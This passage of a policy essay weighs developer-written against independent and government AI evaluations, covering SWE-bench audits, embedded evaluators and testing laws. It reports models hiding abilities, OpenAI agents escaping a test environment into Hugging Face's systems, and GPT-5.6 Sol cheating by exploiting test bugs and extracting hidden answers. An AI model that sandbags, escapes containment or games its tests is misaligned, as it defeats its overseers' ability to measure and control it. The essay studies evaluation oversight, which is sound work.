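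One argument for developer-designed tests is that, for many capabilities, a developer will write a better test than anyone else could. This is easier to defend than the idea that developers should write every test, which hardly anyone proposes.

### What developers have that others lack

The company that trained a model has had months to learn which prompts, tools and settings produce its best results. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford memo, lists expertise and low cost as the advantages of tests written by AI companies.

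However, large gains in elicitation have also come from outside the developer. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 fixed 2.7 percent of a set of software faults with an early harness and 28.3 percent with a later one called CodeR. OpenAI attributes such gains to "community-led progress". A company that knows how to raise a model's score also knows how to lower it, and Thurnherr and colleagues note that a model can be prompted or trained to hide a particular ability, which would be tempting if a high score on a dangerous capability could delay a launch. Readers of a company's report have little chance of spotting this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting checklist and found none that described its elicitation in full.

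Developers also have access to their models that customers don't. Criminals who downloaded or stole a model's weights could train away its refusals, so an evaluator who wants to measure what the model could then help them do must be able to train it further too. Some tests for deception require access to a model's inner workings. Only the developer has the versions it hasn't released, which it wants to keep from competitors.

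But a company can give outsiders access to its models. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest special research interfaces, work on the company's own servers, or a legal duty to share. They also point out that writing a test can require less access than running it, since an outsider can write a test for models in general without seeing any particular one. The exception is elicitation by hand, where the writer tries something, looks at the answer and tries again. The access argument does favour the developer in that case, at least until someone requires it to share access.

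A company can also test early and often. OpenAI's safety framework, as the company described it in 2024, calls for tests before, during and after training. An outside evaluator that has only four days, as SecureBio did, can't do that. This is a good reason for companies to run tests, but they can run tests that other people wrote, as OpenAI did when it adopted SWE-bench, an outside benchmark, as one of its measures of risk. A company that sees the same score every week may also gradually tune its model to the test, even without meaning to.

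The last advantage is secrecy. A good test of help with chemical weapons may have to spell out the steps at which amateurs fail, and every extra author could leak them. This favors having few authors, but they needn't work for an AI company. Government specialists can contribute without taking secrets outside government, whereas Thurnherr and colleagues say that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in private firms and, for the most sensitive material, impossible. They also warn against exaggerating the need for secrecy. Much of the work on biological tests, such as checking whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory method, requires no security clearance.

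### Sorting tests by who should write them

Thurnherr and colleagues think the answer depends on the test. They compare four ways of getting one written:

- A government AI institute writes it alone. The institute is independent and can use classified information, but it needs a lot of staff and money, and outside evaluators gain no experience.
- The institute writes it with hired experts. This adds specialist knowledge, along with the work of coordinating everyone.
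- The institute or an AI company gives a third party a grant to write it independently. Third parties can experiment and replicate one another's work, but the funder has less control over quality.
- An AI company writes it. The company has the expertise and can work cheaply, but it has a conflict of interest and little oversight.

The memo refers to nine criteria for choosing among them but numbers only eight, four about the risk and four about the method. Its own examples are about biological weapons and hacking. The table applies the eight criteria to two other tests. One measures whether a model gives usable help with making a chemical weapon after attempts to remove its safeguards. The other measures whether a model can repair ordinary software. The table's entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

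| Criterion | Help with chemical weapons | General coding |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Rare | Common among programmers |
| Sensitive information | Probably, some of it classified | None |
| Urgency | High if no adequate test exists | Low, as many tests exist |
| Incentive to prevent harm | Weak for a company, since the public bears most of the harm | Stronger, since customers notice bad code |
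| Access to the model | Deep, including further training | Ordinary paid access |
| Cost | High | Moderate, as public code supplies the tasks |
| Skill with the method | High | Moderate |
| Ease of checking the test | Low, since few people may see it | High, since anyone can run it |

The sorting then means identifying who is capable of writing the test and choosing the most suitable of them. That choice depends on who would be fastest, who is independent enough given the stakes, and, if the writer's interests differ from the public's, whether a public body could tell if the test didn't work.

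The chemical test requires model access, technical skill and a security clearance, so the first step rules out most candidates. The developer has the access and the skill but probably not the clearance, and a university group probably lacks all three. That leaves a government institute, perhaps working with cleared contractors, provided that it can get deep access to the model. Thurnherr and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a test of detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. More organisations could write a test that used only unclassified information and measured how much a model helps novices. For the biological version of that test, Thurnherr and colleagues would fund several third parties and perhaps also require AI companies to write tests that others can verify.

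Almost anyone in the field can write the coding test, so the choice of who designs it depends on speed and on whether outsiders can check the work. A developer is a reasonable choice because it meets both criteria, though a third party could too.

This is an awkward result for the developers' case. Their special access and the need for secrecy matter most for the chemical test, which the criteria give to government. They do best on the coding test, where they have the least that others lack. Even there, the argument relies on outsiders noticing when a test is bad. OpenAI's experience with two coding benchmarks shows how well that works in practice. (One of the memo's authors, Chan Jun Shern, also helped to create the first of them.)

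### SWE-bench Verified

Developers also argue that an outsider's test can make a model look weaker than it is, which is dangerous when the score feeds into a decision about risk. OpenAI suspected that SWE-bench understated models' abilities in this way.

Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and proposes a change. SWE-bench then runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works.

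The hidden tests came with the original repairs, and many check details specific to those repairs. In one problem from the scikit-learn project, a user complained that the software ignored a setting. To pass, the new code must issue a warning in the exact words the maintainers chose in a discussion that the model is never shown.

OpenAI had 93 Python developers examine 1,699 of the SWE-bench problems, with three reviewing each one. It discarded any problem in which at least one reviewer saw a serious fault, which removed 68.3 percent, and chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. On the best available harness, GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of the new set, compared with 16 percent of the original. Some of the rise may have come from easier problems, but OpenAI also saw scores rise among problems of similar difficulty.

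So the outside test probably understated GPT-4o's ability by a wide margin. It is less clear that only a developer could have noticed this. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the faults, and it worked with SWE-bench's creators on the new version. The company mostly added scale. It had each problem reviewed three times, for about 5,100 reviews in all, which most academic groups would struggle to organise. OpenAI also had conflicting incentives. A higher coding score makes a model more attractive to customers, but the company also counted coding ability towards its measure of how dangerous a model might be if it acted autonomously.

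Eighteen months later, in February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark it had created. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features the problem description didn't mention. Another 5.1 percent had other faults.

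The 59.4 percent is a share of the problems that o3 found hard. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the full 500. A model that failed all 82 could score at most

(500 − 82) / 500 ≈ 84 percent,

and the best score at the time was already 80.9 percent. Further progress would have depended largely on guessing or remembering what the faulty tests wanted. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning showed that it knew the release notes of the later, repaired software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three reproduced the original repair or the wording of the description for some problems.

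OpenAI's audit started from o3's failures, so it was bound to find mostly tests that were too strict. Tests that are too lenient show up among the successes. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) cites a study, SWE-ABS, that added stronger tests to Verified. The stronger tests rejected about 20 percent of the top 30 systems' solutions that had passed the original tests. By the paper's own figures, the top 30 systems solve about 75 percent of the benchmark on average. If the two sets of figures can be combined, stronger tests would lower that average by about 15 points. The paper estimates that loosening the overly strict tests would raise the median system's score by at most 9 points. Verified may therefore have scored these systems too high overall, although OpenAI's audit alone would suggest that it scored them too low.

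### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in the same style. Scale AI, which made it, lists 1,865 problems, 731 of them public, from 41 codebases. OpenAI had checked Pro for contamination and found much less than in Verified, but it published no audit of Pro's tests until July.

Outsiders were quicker. The LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared the day after OpenAI's recommendation. The poster had used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen problems and found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One problem requires a way to register with an invitation and no email address, yet both of its tests supply an email address. Another problem's tests come from a buggy version of the software, so a correct solution fails. A commenter later reported auditing the whole public set and finding 15 to 24 percent of it unsolvable.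 The commenter had told the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

Then in May Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, claimed that Pro's automatic graders had misjudged about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

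OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026, after the top score on Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 problems as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers looked at each of the 286 and found 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the problems were broken and retracted its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 problems that the filter had passed.

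The audit supports the developers' case less than it seems to. OpenAI put in far more work than the LessWrong poster could, and the result carried more weight. But other people had been reporting faults in Pro for almost five months, and OpenAI had recommended the benchmark without finding the faults.

OpenAI also had a stake in the outcome. Its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis dropped Pro, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points in the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. This doesn't show that OpenAI retracted its recommendation for commercial reasons, and the faults it described are real. But a company has more reason to look for faults in a test on which its product does badly. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly says that one benefit of independent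 evaluation is that evaluators can choose which risks to test without a conflict of interest.

### Checks on OpenAI's audit

Other researchers could not easily verify the 30 percent without evidence about individual problems. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, removed faulty problems from Pro only where somebody had released such evidence. An earlier public audit by another researcher accounted for 112 of the 113 problems removed, and OpenAI's audit for one. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI released its reviewers' labels for SWE-bench, and two years later Aggarwal and Hu used them to test a new method of finding faults.

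Scale AI has since worked with Reflection AI, another AI company, to review all 731 public problems. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 and discarded 89, together 66 percent of the set. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. When an engineer changed a description, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original had to solve the problem from the new text alone.

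The 66 percent is more than double OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures cover different kinds of faults. In 247 of the 480 cases, the main fault was in the grading software or the computer environment, which OpenAI's four main categories don't include. The categories that roughly match OpenAI's are unstated requirements (141 problems), descriptions that contradict the tests (15) and inadequate tests (34). These add up to 190 problems, or 26 percent. Scale AI is not a neutral judge of its own benchmark, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these faults, so its agreement with OpenAI is some evidence that they are real.

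Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University ran a more independent check. They gave two AI models the description and tests for each problem and asked whether every reasonable solution would pass. They counted a problem as too strict only if both models answered no. On problems with known answers, this method caught 89 percent of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the sound ones. It flagged 23 percent of the problems in Verified and 35 percent of those in Pro.

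The method makes mistakes in both directions, and a standard formula corrects for them. If it catches a share *r* of the faulty problems and wrongly flags a share *f* of the sound ones, then

true share = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

The result for Verified is still about 23 percent. On Pro, the method caught only 78 percent of the known faulty problems, and nobody knows what share of sound problems it flags (*f*). If *f* is 4 percent, as on Verified, about 42 percent of Pro's problems have overly strict tests. If *f* is 15 percent, about 32 percent do. Neither figure includes other kinds of fault, so OpenAI's 30 percent for all kinds may be too low. The check isn't fully independent of OpenAI, because some of the known answers came from the company's 2024 labels. It also used clear cases, which are easier to judge than most.

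For Verified, Aggarwal and Hu also ran the code. They had a model loosen the tests it agreed were too strict, then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed, and 61 percent passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of failed solutions passed, so part of the 61 percent probably reflects weaker tests rather than correct solutions.

These checks also suggest that developers are losing their advantage as auditors. In 2024, finding the faults took 93 people. Aggarwal and Hu used two AI models for the judging. Dan and colleagues had strong coding agents attempt the tasks, and found 39 suspicious problems that a comparison of the written materials had missed. Developers can use the strongest models first, but other auditors can do much of the same work once those models are on sale.

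OpenAI and Scale AI still disagree about what to do with a faulty benchmark. OpenAI wants experienced programmers to write new benchmarks. Scale AI kept 642 problems and released them as a second version. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4 percent on it, GPT-6 Astra 96.9 percent, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested 87.2 percent. Dan and colleagues accept that small differences between the top scores no longer mean much, but they argue the benchmark is still useful for comparing cheaper models. Both positions are reasonable, since a developer tracking the most capable models and a customer choosing a cheap one need different tests.

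Developers have some influence over which tests other people use, but not control. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard to Pro as developers shifted there, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, but Artificial Analysis dropped Pro before OpenAI did. CAISI ran Verified on DeepSeek V4 Pro two months after OpenAI had withdrawn it, and in October 2026 *TestJack*, an audit of coding benchmarks, still described Verified as the de facto standard.

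## The case for tests designed by outside evaluators or regulators

OpenAI's reversal on SWE-bench Pro may have been entirely justified, but many people would prefer that nobody had to wonder about the motive. They think a party with a stake in a score should not choose the test.

The premise doesn't depend on anyone cheating. Suppose that two companies have equally good models, that nine benchmarks exist, and that each model has an even chance of winning on each one. Each company wants to publish three benchmarks on which it leads. The chance that a given company has at least three wins to pick from is

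1 − (1 + 9 + 36) / 2⁹ ≈ 91 percent.

Suppose two companies compare their models on nine benchmarks, and each company has an even chance of winning each benchmark, independent of the others. In 82 percent of cases, both companies win at least three, so each can publish three benchmarks it won and leave out the rest, and every number they publish is correct. If an outsider picked the three benchmarks in advance, a given company would win all three only one time in eight.

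Developers control the choice of benchmark, and Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers also largely decide who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments may add "robust methodological independence", among other things.

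Some critics would put independent evaluators in charge of designing tests, and others would put governments in charge. Both groups have to answer the developers' objection that outsiders have less skill, access and time. They also have to account for the flaws in SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro, both written by outsiders, which show that independence protects against self-serving choices of test but not careless ones.

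### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of evaluation organisations. In 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the forum, including the research institute RAND, SecureBio, and the nonprofits Transluce and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It adds that the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

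AEF-1 mainly governs the relationship between evaluator and developer. SecureBio, which helped to write it, has published how it meets each of the main requirements:

- Access and resources: SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the company will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. If the access was inadequate, its public report says so.
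- Conflicts of interest: It sometimes accepts money from a developer to cover its costs, but never money that depends on the result, and it discloses the arrangement either way.
- Freedom of analysis: It chooses the methods and controls the interpretation and the writing. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information.
- Openness about method: It reports which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, on which versions of the model and over what period.
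- Sensitive information: It withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property, but a developer can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction affects its conclusions.

A report that met these requirements would contain most of what was missing from the records in Every Eval Ever. SecureBio also reports only overall statistics, so that developers can't identify particular tasks and optimise for them, but this practice is less helpful to a shared repository.

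The standard lets evaluators design the tests, but the developer still controls the infrastructure. An evaluator with too little time, like SecureBio with Astra, can help readers by saying so, but they still won't learn what a longer test would have found. The evaluator could also refuse to work under such conditions, but then there might be no outside test.

Developers also doubt that outsiders' methods have kept up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. That is a poor way to test a model that can use tools and work on a task for hours. But the evaluators and AI companies who spoke to NPR agreed that evaluation science is far from good enough to guarantee how a system will behave. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans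 might lose control of AI, told NPR that results rarely reveal much beyond the settings of the test. Developers' own tests have the same problem, which is a reason to be cautious about every score but only a weak reason to let developers design the tests.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models by sending prompts to a version the developer makes available. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then made a similar commitment.

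The Forum responded on September 18 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

1. Companies should use evaluators that they don't own or govern and that have no other significant business with them. No payment should depend on the findings.
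2. They should embed several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter, and the company should have only a limited time to request redactions, on narrow grounds.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or through loss of funding.
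5. Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, with exceptions to protect the data of customers and other third parties.

The second condition is the most useful for a shared repository because it treats disagreements between evaluators as something to publish. Several signatories run organisations that companies might hire as embedded evaluators, so they too have a stake in the idea. But they signed in a personal capacity, and the conditions look sensible regardless of who proposes them.

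*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes what such an arrangement could involve. Evaluators would first examine how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models have harmful tendencies such as deception. They would be present continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. They would receive any information they requested unless the company gave them a specific reason for refusing. At present, a developer can choose what to offer evaluators. In their safety policies, Anthropic promises outside tests "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible".

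Outside evaluators have tried this twice. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

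The first trial is fairly good evidence that outsiders have the necessary skill, since one person found faults that the company's staff had missed. The second shows that evaluators can work in a company's offices and still lack the access they need.

Developers worry that evaluators on site may see trade secrets unrelated to their work or find something that leads to a lawsuit, and that helping them will take up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising the evaluators, restricting what they can take out of the building, and using contracts with a cooling-off period. They point out that inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

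Embedding would be less useful for settling disputes over capability scores. Its main purpose is to examine a company's practices, and the results depend on live systems that other evaluators can't access. A repository could hold the quarterly reports, but nobody could use them to rerun the assessment.

Other critics think embedding will give companies too much influence over their evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues fear it will make evaluation on the companies' terms seem normal. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

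The arrangement also depends on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. But Balesni also said his former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties, and if he is correct, embedded evaluators will learn less from them.

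### Two scores for each benchmark

A more modest reform would target the scores that companies publish when they release a model, which are often hard to compare even on the same benchmark. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, then used all 500 for Claude 4. OpenAI used 477 from o3-mini onwards. Anthropic averaged its results over 25 attempts for Opus 4.6 and over five for Opus 4.7.

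A May 2026 proposal would have outside auditors run these tests instead. A company would give the auditor its model at least a week before release. The auditor would run each benchmark in a standard setup and, if the company wished, again with the company's own tools. The auditor would publish the scores when the model came out.

The second run accommodates the developers' argument about elicitation, since a standard harness may understate the ability of a model trained to work with particular tools. Suppose model A scores 80 percent with its developer's tools and 70 percent in the standard setup, while model B scores 76 and 74. A leads when each model uses its developer's tools, but B leads in the standard setup. The scores with developers' tools are more useful to a customer who will use those tools, and the standard scores are more useful to a researcher who wants to hold the tools constant.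 With only one score per model, neither would know that the ranking depended on the setup.

However, the company would still tell the auditor which benchmarks to run. DeepSeek could have asked for science and mathematics tests, and an auditor would have confirmed that V4 Pro did well on them without running the hacking puzzles or PortBench. The proposal would therefore settle many disputes about method but leave the most important choice to the company. The obvious fix is to let the auditor add its own benchmarks.

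Somebody would also have to design the standard setup, and the auditor would need to check that it had tested the model the company released. The proposal's supporters accept that this check is difficult. A week should be enough to run existing benchmarks, but a new test of a dangerous capability may need much longer.

### What companies did with outsiders' findings

Independent tests are of limited use if companies ignore the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of what happened after outsiders reported a problem. The researchers collected 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

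They then narrowed these down to 211 adverse findings that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers searched for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding.

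There was no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent. The researchers found some government policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one involved binding action.

The 86 percent is best read as an upper limit on how often companies failed to act. A company that quietly fixed a fault, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies have reasons to do this, since crediting the evaluator draws attention to the fault and describing the repair in detail might help attackers. If companies had secretly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the rate of inaction would fall to 43 percent. Nobody outside the companies, including the public that has to rely on these evaluations, can check whether the real share is half or close to zero.

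The study also depends on the researchers' judgement of which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate. Its first author, Stephen Casper, co-wrote the paper on embedded assessments and signed the Forum's letter, so he is not neutral either. The counts still support the point that outsiders have published hundreds of reports without any reliable procedure for making a company reply, though this does not settle who should design tests. A shared repository could help by placing the company's answer, or its absence, next to each finding, but only a regulator could require an answer.

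### The EU's power to test models

Governments can demand the access that independent evaluators have to request. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can either check whether a company is complying with the Act, if the company's documents don't provide enough information, or investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The European Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

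The Article 92 power is the strongest available answer to the objection about access, and it gives the evaluator some control over the timetable. But it is a power to investigate particular cases, and companies don't have to pass an official test before they release a model. There is little public sign so far that the AI Office has used the power, so it is too early to say which tests it would choose or how well it would run them.

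The companies remain responsible for routine testing. The Act requires the developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and the accompanying Code of Practice requires signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators do so too, as Charnock and colleagues note. The code calls for "appropriate" access for those evaluators but doesn't explain what that means in practice.

A regulator that designs tests also needs someone to check its work. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a body that would publish standards for evaluations of general-purpose models, approve outside evaluators, and audit the methods and results of everyone who ran such evaluations, including the AI Office. Auditing the AI Office matters because governments can also have a stake in the results, as the US Commerce Secretary's comments on the first DeepSeek study suggest.

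### DualChem

Few governments have enough specialists to write many tests alone. The United States has tried to solve this by working with Scale AI, the maker of SWE-bench Pro, which agreed in February 2025 to develop tests with the government centre that later became CAISI. In its announcement, *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure at great cost. Developers could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the government.

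The first benchmark from this partnership, DualChem, appeared in October 2026. By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale asked which areas of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts put together 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help someone make a useful material or a harmful one. Scale keeps the data held out.

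Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models often assessed a question's danger differently from the experts. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dual-use, it usually answered. Scale's researchers did not find that models refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected to.

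The finding about refusals is probably more informative than the accuracy scores. Because the questions are deliberately ambiguous, a model that gets 67 percent right has chemistry skills that could help either a legitimate chemist or a criminal. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Accuracy scores can't measure that without a comparison group, which GAO's tests also lacked.

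A developer could also dispute the standard for refusals. DualChem uses experts' ratings of each question's severity, but a company might reasonably decide to give a verified university chemist answers that it would refuse to give an anonymous user. Giving everyone access to the full results would not settle this dispute, because it is about the test's validity.

The division of labour in DualChem is broadly sensible. The government picks the danger it wants to know about, a contractor supplies the technical skill, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says that policy decisions belong to the government. It is less clear whether Scale counts as independent. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in 2025, and the Forum's letter would exclude an embedded evaluator owned by a frontier company.

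The government is also developing tests without Scale. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme of standardised, independent evaluations on "blind" data that the models are not supposed to have seen.

### The unpublished American framework

The public knows roughly what DualChem measures, but not what result would worry the US government. Axios reported on August 4, 2026 that the administration would not release the updated version of the White House's framework for voluntary testing of frontier models. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, writes that this keeps secret which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use, who the "trusted partners" are, and who can get early access to models. The government also won't publish the reasoning behind its decisions.

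Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that some details should stay classified because they could help attackers, but he argues that definitions and criteria carry little of that risk. CAISI's handling of PortBench supports his argument, because critics can dispute the published protocol and scores without seeing the tasks.

When the criteria are also secret, outsiders have no basis for challenging a decision. If the government approves a model, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators tested it properly or the company had political connections. Londoño says the same doubts arise when the government acts against a model, citing the export controls it imposed on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. He concedes that the companies are probably told what the government is testing, so they may know more. But a rival company, an academic or a court would have trouble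 contesting the result.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government first responded with 132 pages, with almost everything blacked out. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined, in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, to produce key documents.

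The framework may be excellent, but an unpublished test loses much of the advantage people expect from state control, because the public must trust the government much as it would otherwise have to trust the developer.

### State laws on independent verifiers

American states have taken a different approach by passing laws about the organisations that do the testing. Kalkar and colleagues call these independent verification organisations, meaning licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets particular requirements. The table covers the main laws and a bill in Congress that would go further.

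| Law | Does it make testing compulsory? | Who picks the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | It requires large frontier developers to get a yearly outside audit from 2028, but no particular capability test | Largely the developer, which describes its use of outside assessments in its own safety framework |
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | No | The verifier, which must show the state that it has documented methods |
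| California AB 1405 (September 2026) | No, but AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | The law sets up a register and leaves the choice of test open |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (May 2026) | No, it creates a voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers | The verifier, working to risk standards that the state sets |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill, July 2026) | Yes, every six months for very large developers | A licensed verifier, with frameworks and standards from CAISI |

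Illinois has the only compulsory scheme among the state laws. The text that Charnock and colleagues quote requires an audit of whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes publishing a framework that describes how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had followed its framework even if the tests in it were weak. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but it doesn't name an authority to approve them.

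Under California's SB 813, a state agency decides which organisations qualify as independent verifiers, and they must demonstrate expertise and independence. But developers don't have to hire a verifier, so the published results may come disproportionately from companies that expected to do well. Connecticut gives companies an incentive to get verified by letting them use the verification as supporting evidence in civil cases.

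Who decides which dangers to test for matters as much as who writes the questions. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a biological weapon or cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They object that this makes a developer's priorities the default and neglects more common harms, such as those to job applicants screened by AI. There is a case for starting with catastrophes while evaluators are scarce, but a legislature should make that choice knowingly.

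Kalkar and colleagues would divide authority over test design. Lawmakers would decide which systems and risks require outside verification. Before testing, the verifier would write a plan naming the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needed. An oversight body would check that the verifier's requests for information were proportionate, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision if the company objected. If the company still withheld something important, the verifier could report that it had insufficient evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company could not get a clean result by denying access.

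This plan answers the developers' objections about access and trade secrets fairly well, but it needs an oversight body and an arbitrator that mostly don't exist yet. It also needs more evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies, and that the two groups often share friends, careers and ideas about which risks matter. Evaluators who are financially independent of a developer may therefore still think of the same tests.

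## How far the designer's choices change the result

Those who want developers to write the tests and those who want outsiders to do it agree that the choice matters, but the evidence on how much it matters mixes three effects. First, some design choices change a score a lot whoever makes them, because there is no agreed way to run the test. Second, some choices favour the party that makes them. Third, a company can run every test fairly but publish only the results it likes. A neutral designer should make fewer self-serving choices, but would still have to make choices where there is no agreed method, and could prevent selective reporting only by also controlling publication.

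### METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures models by their time horizon. It estimates how long software tasks take skilled people, runs the model on the same tasks, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates from one set of runs (METR, 2026).

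The trouble was that Sol often cheated. METR uses the word for a model that exploits bugs in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. Sol packaged exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about one task's hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same harness, so the treatment of those attempts decided the result:

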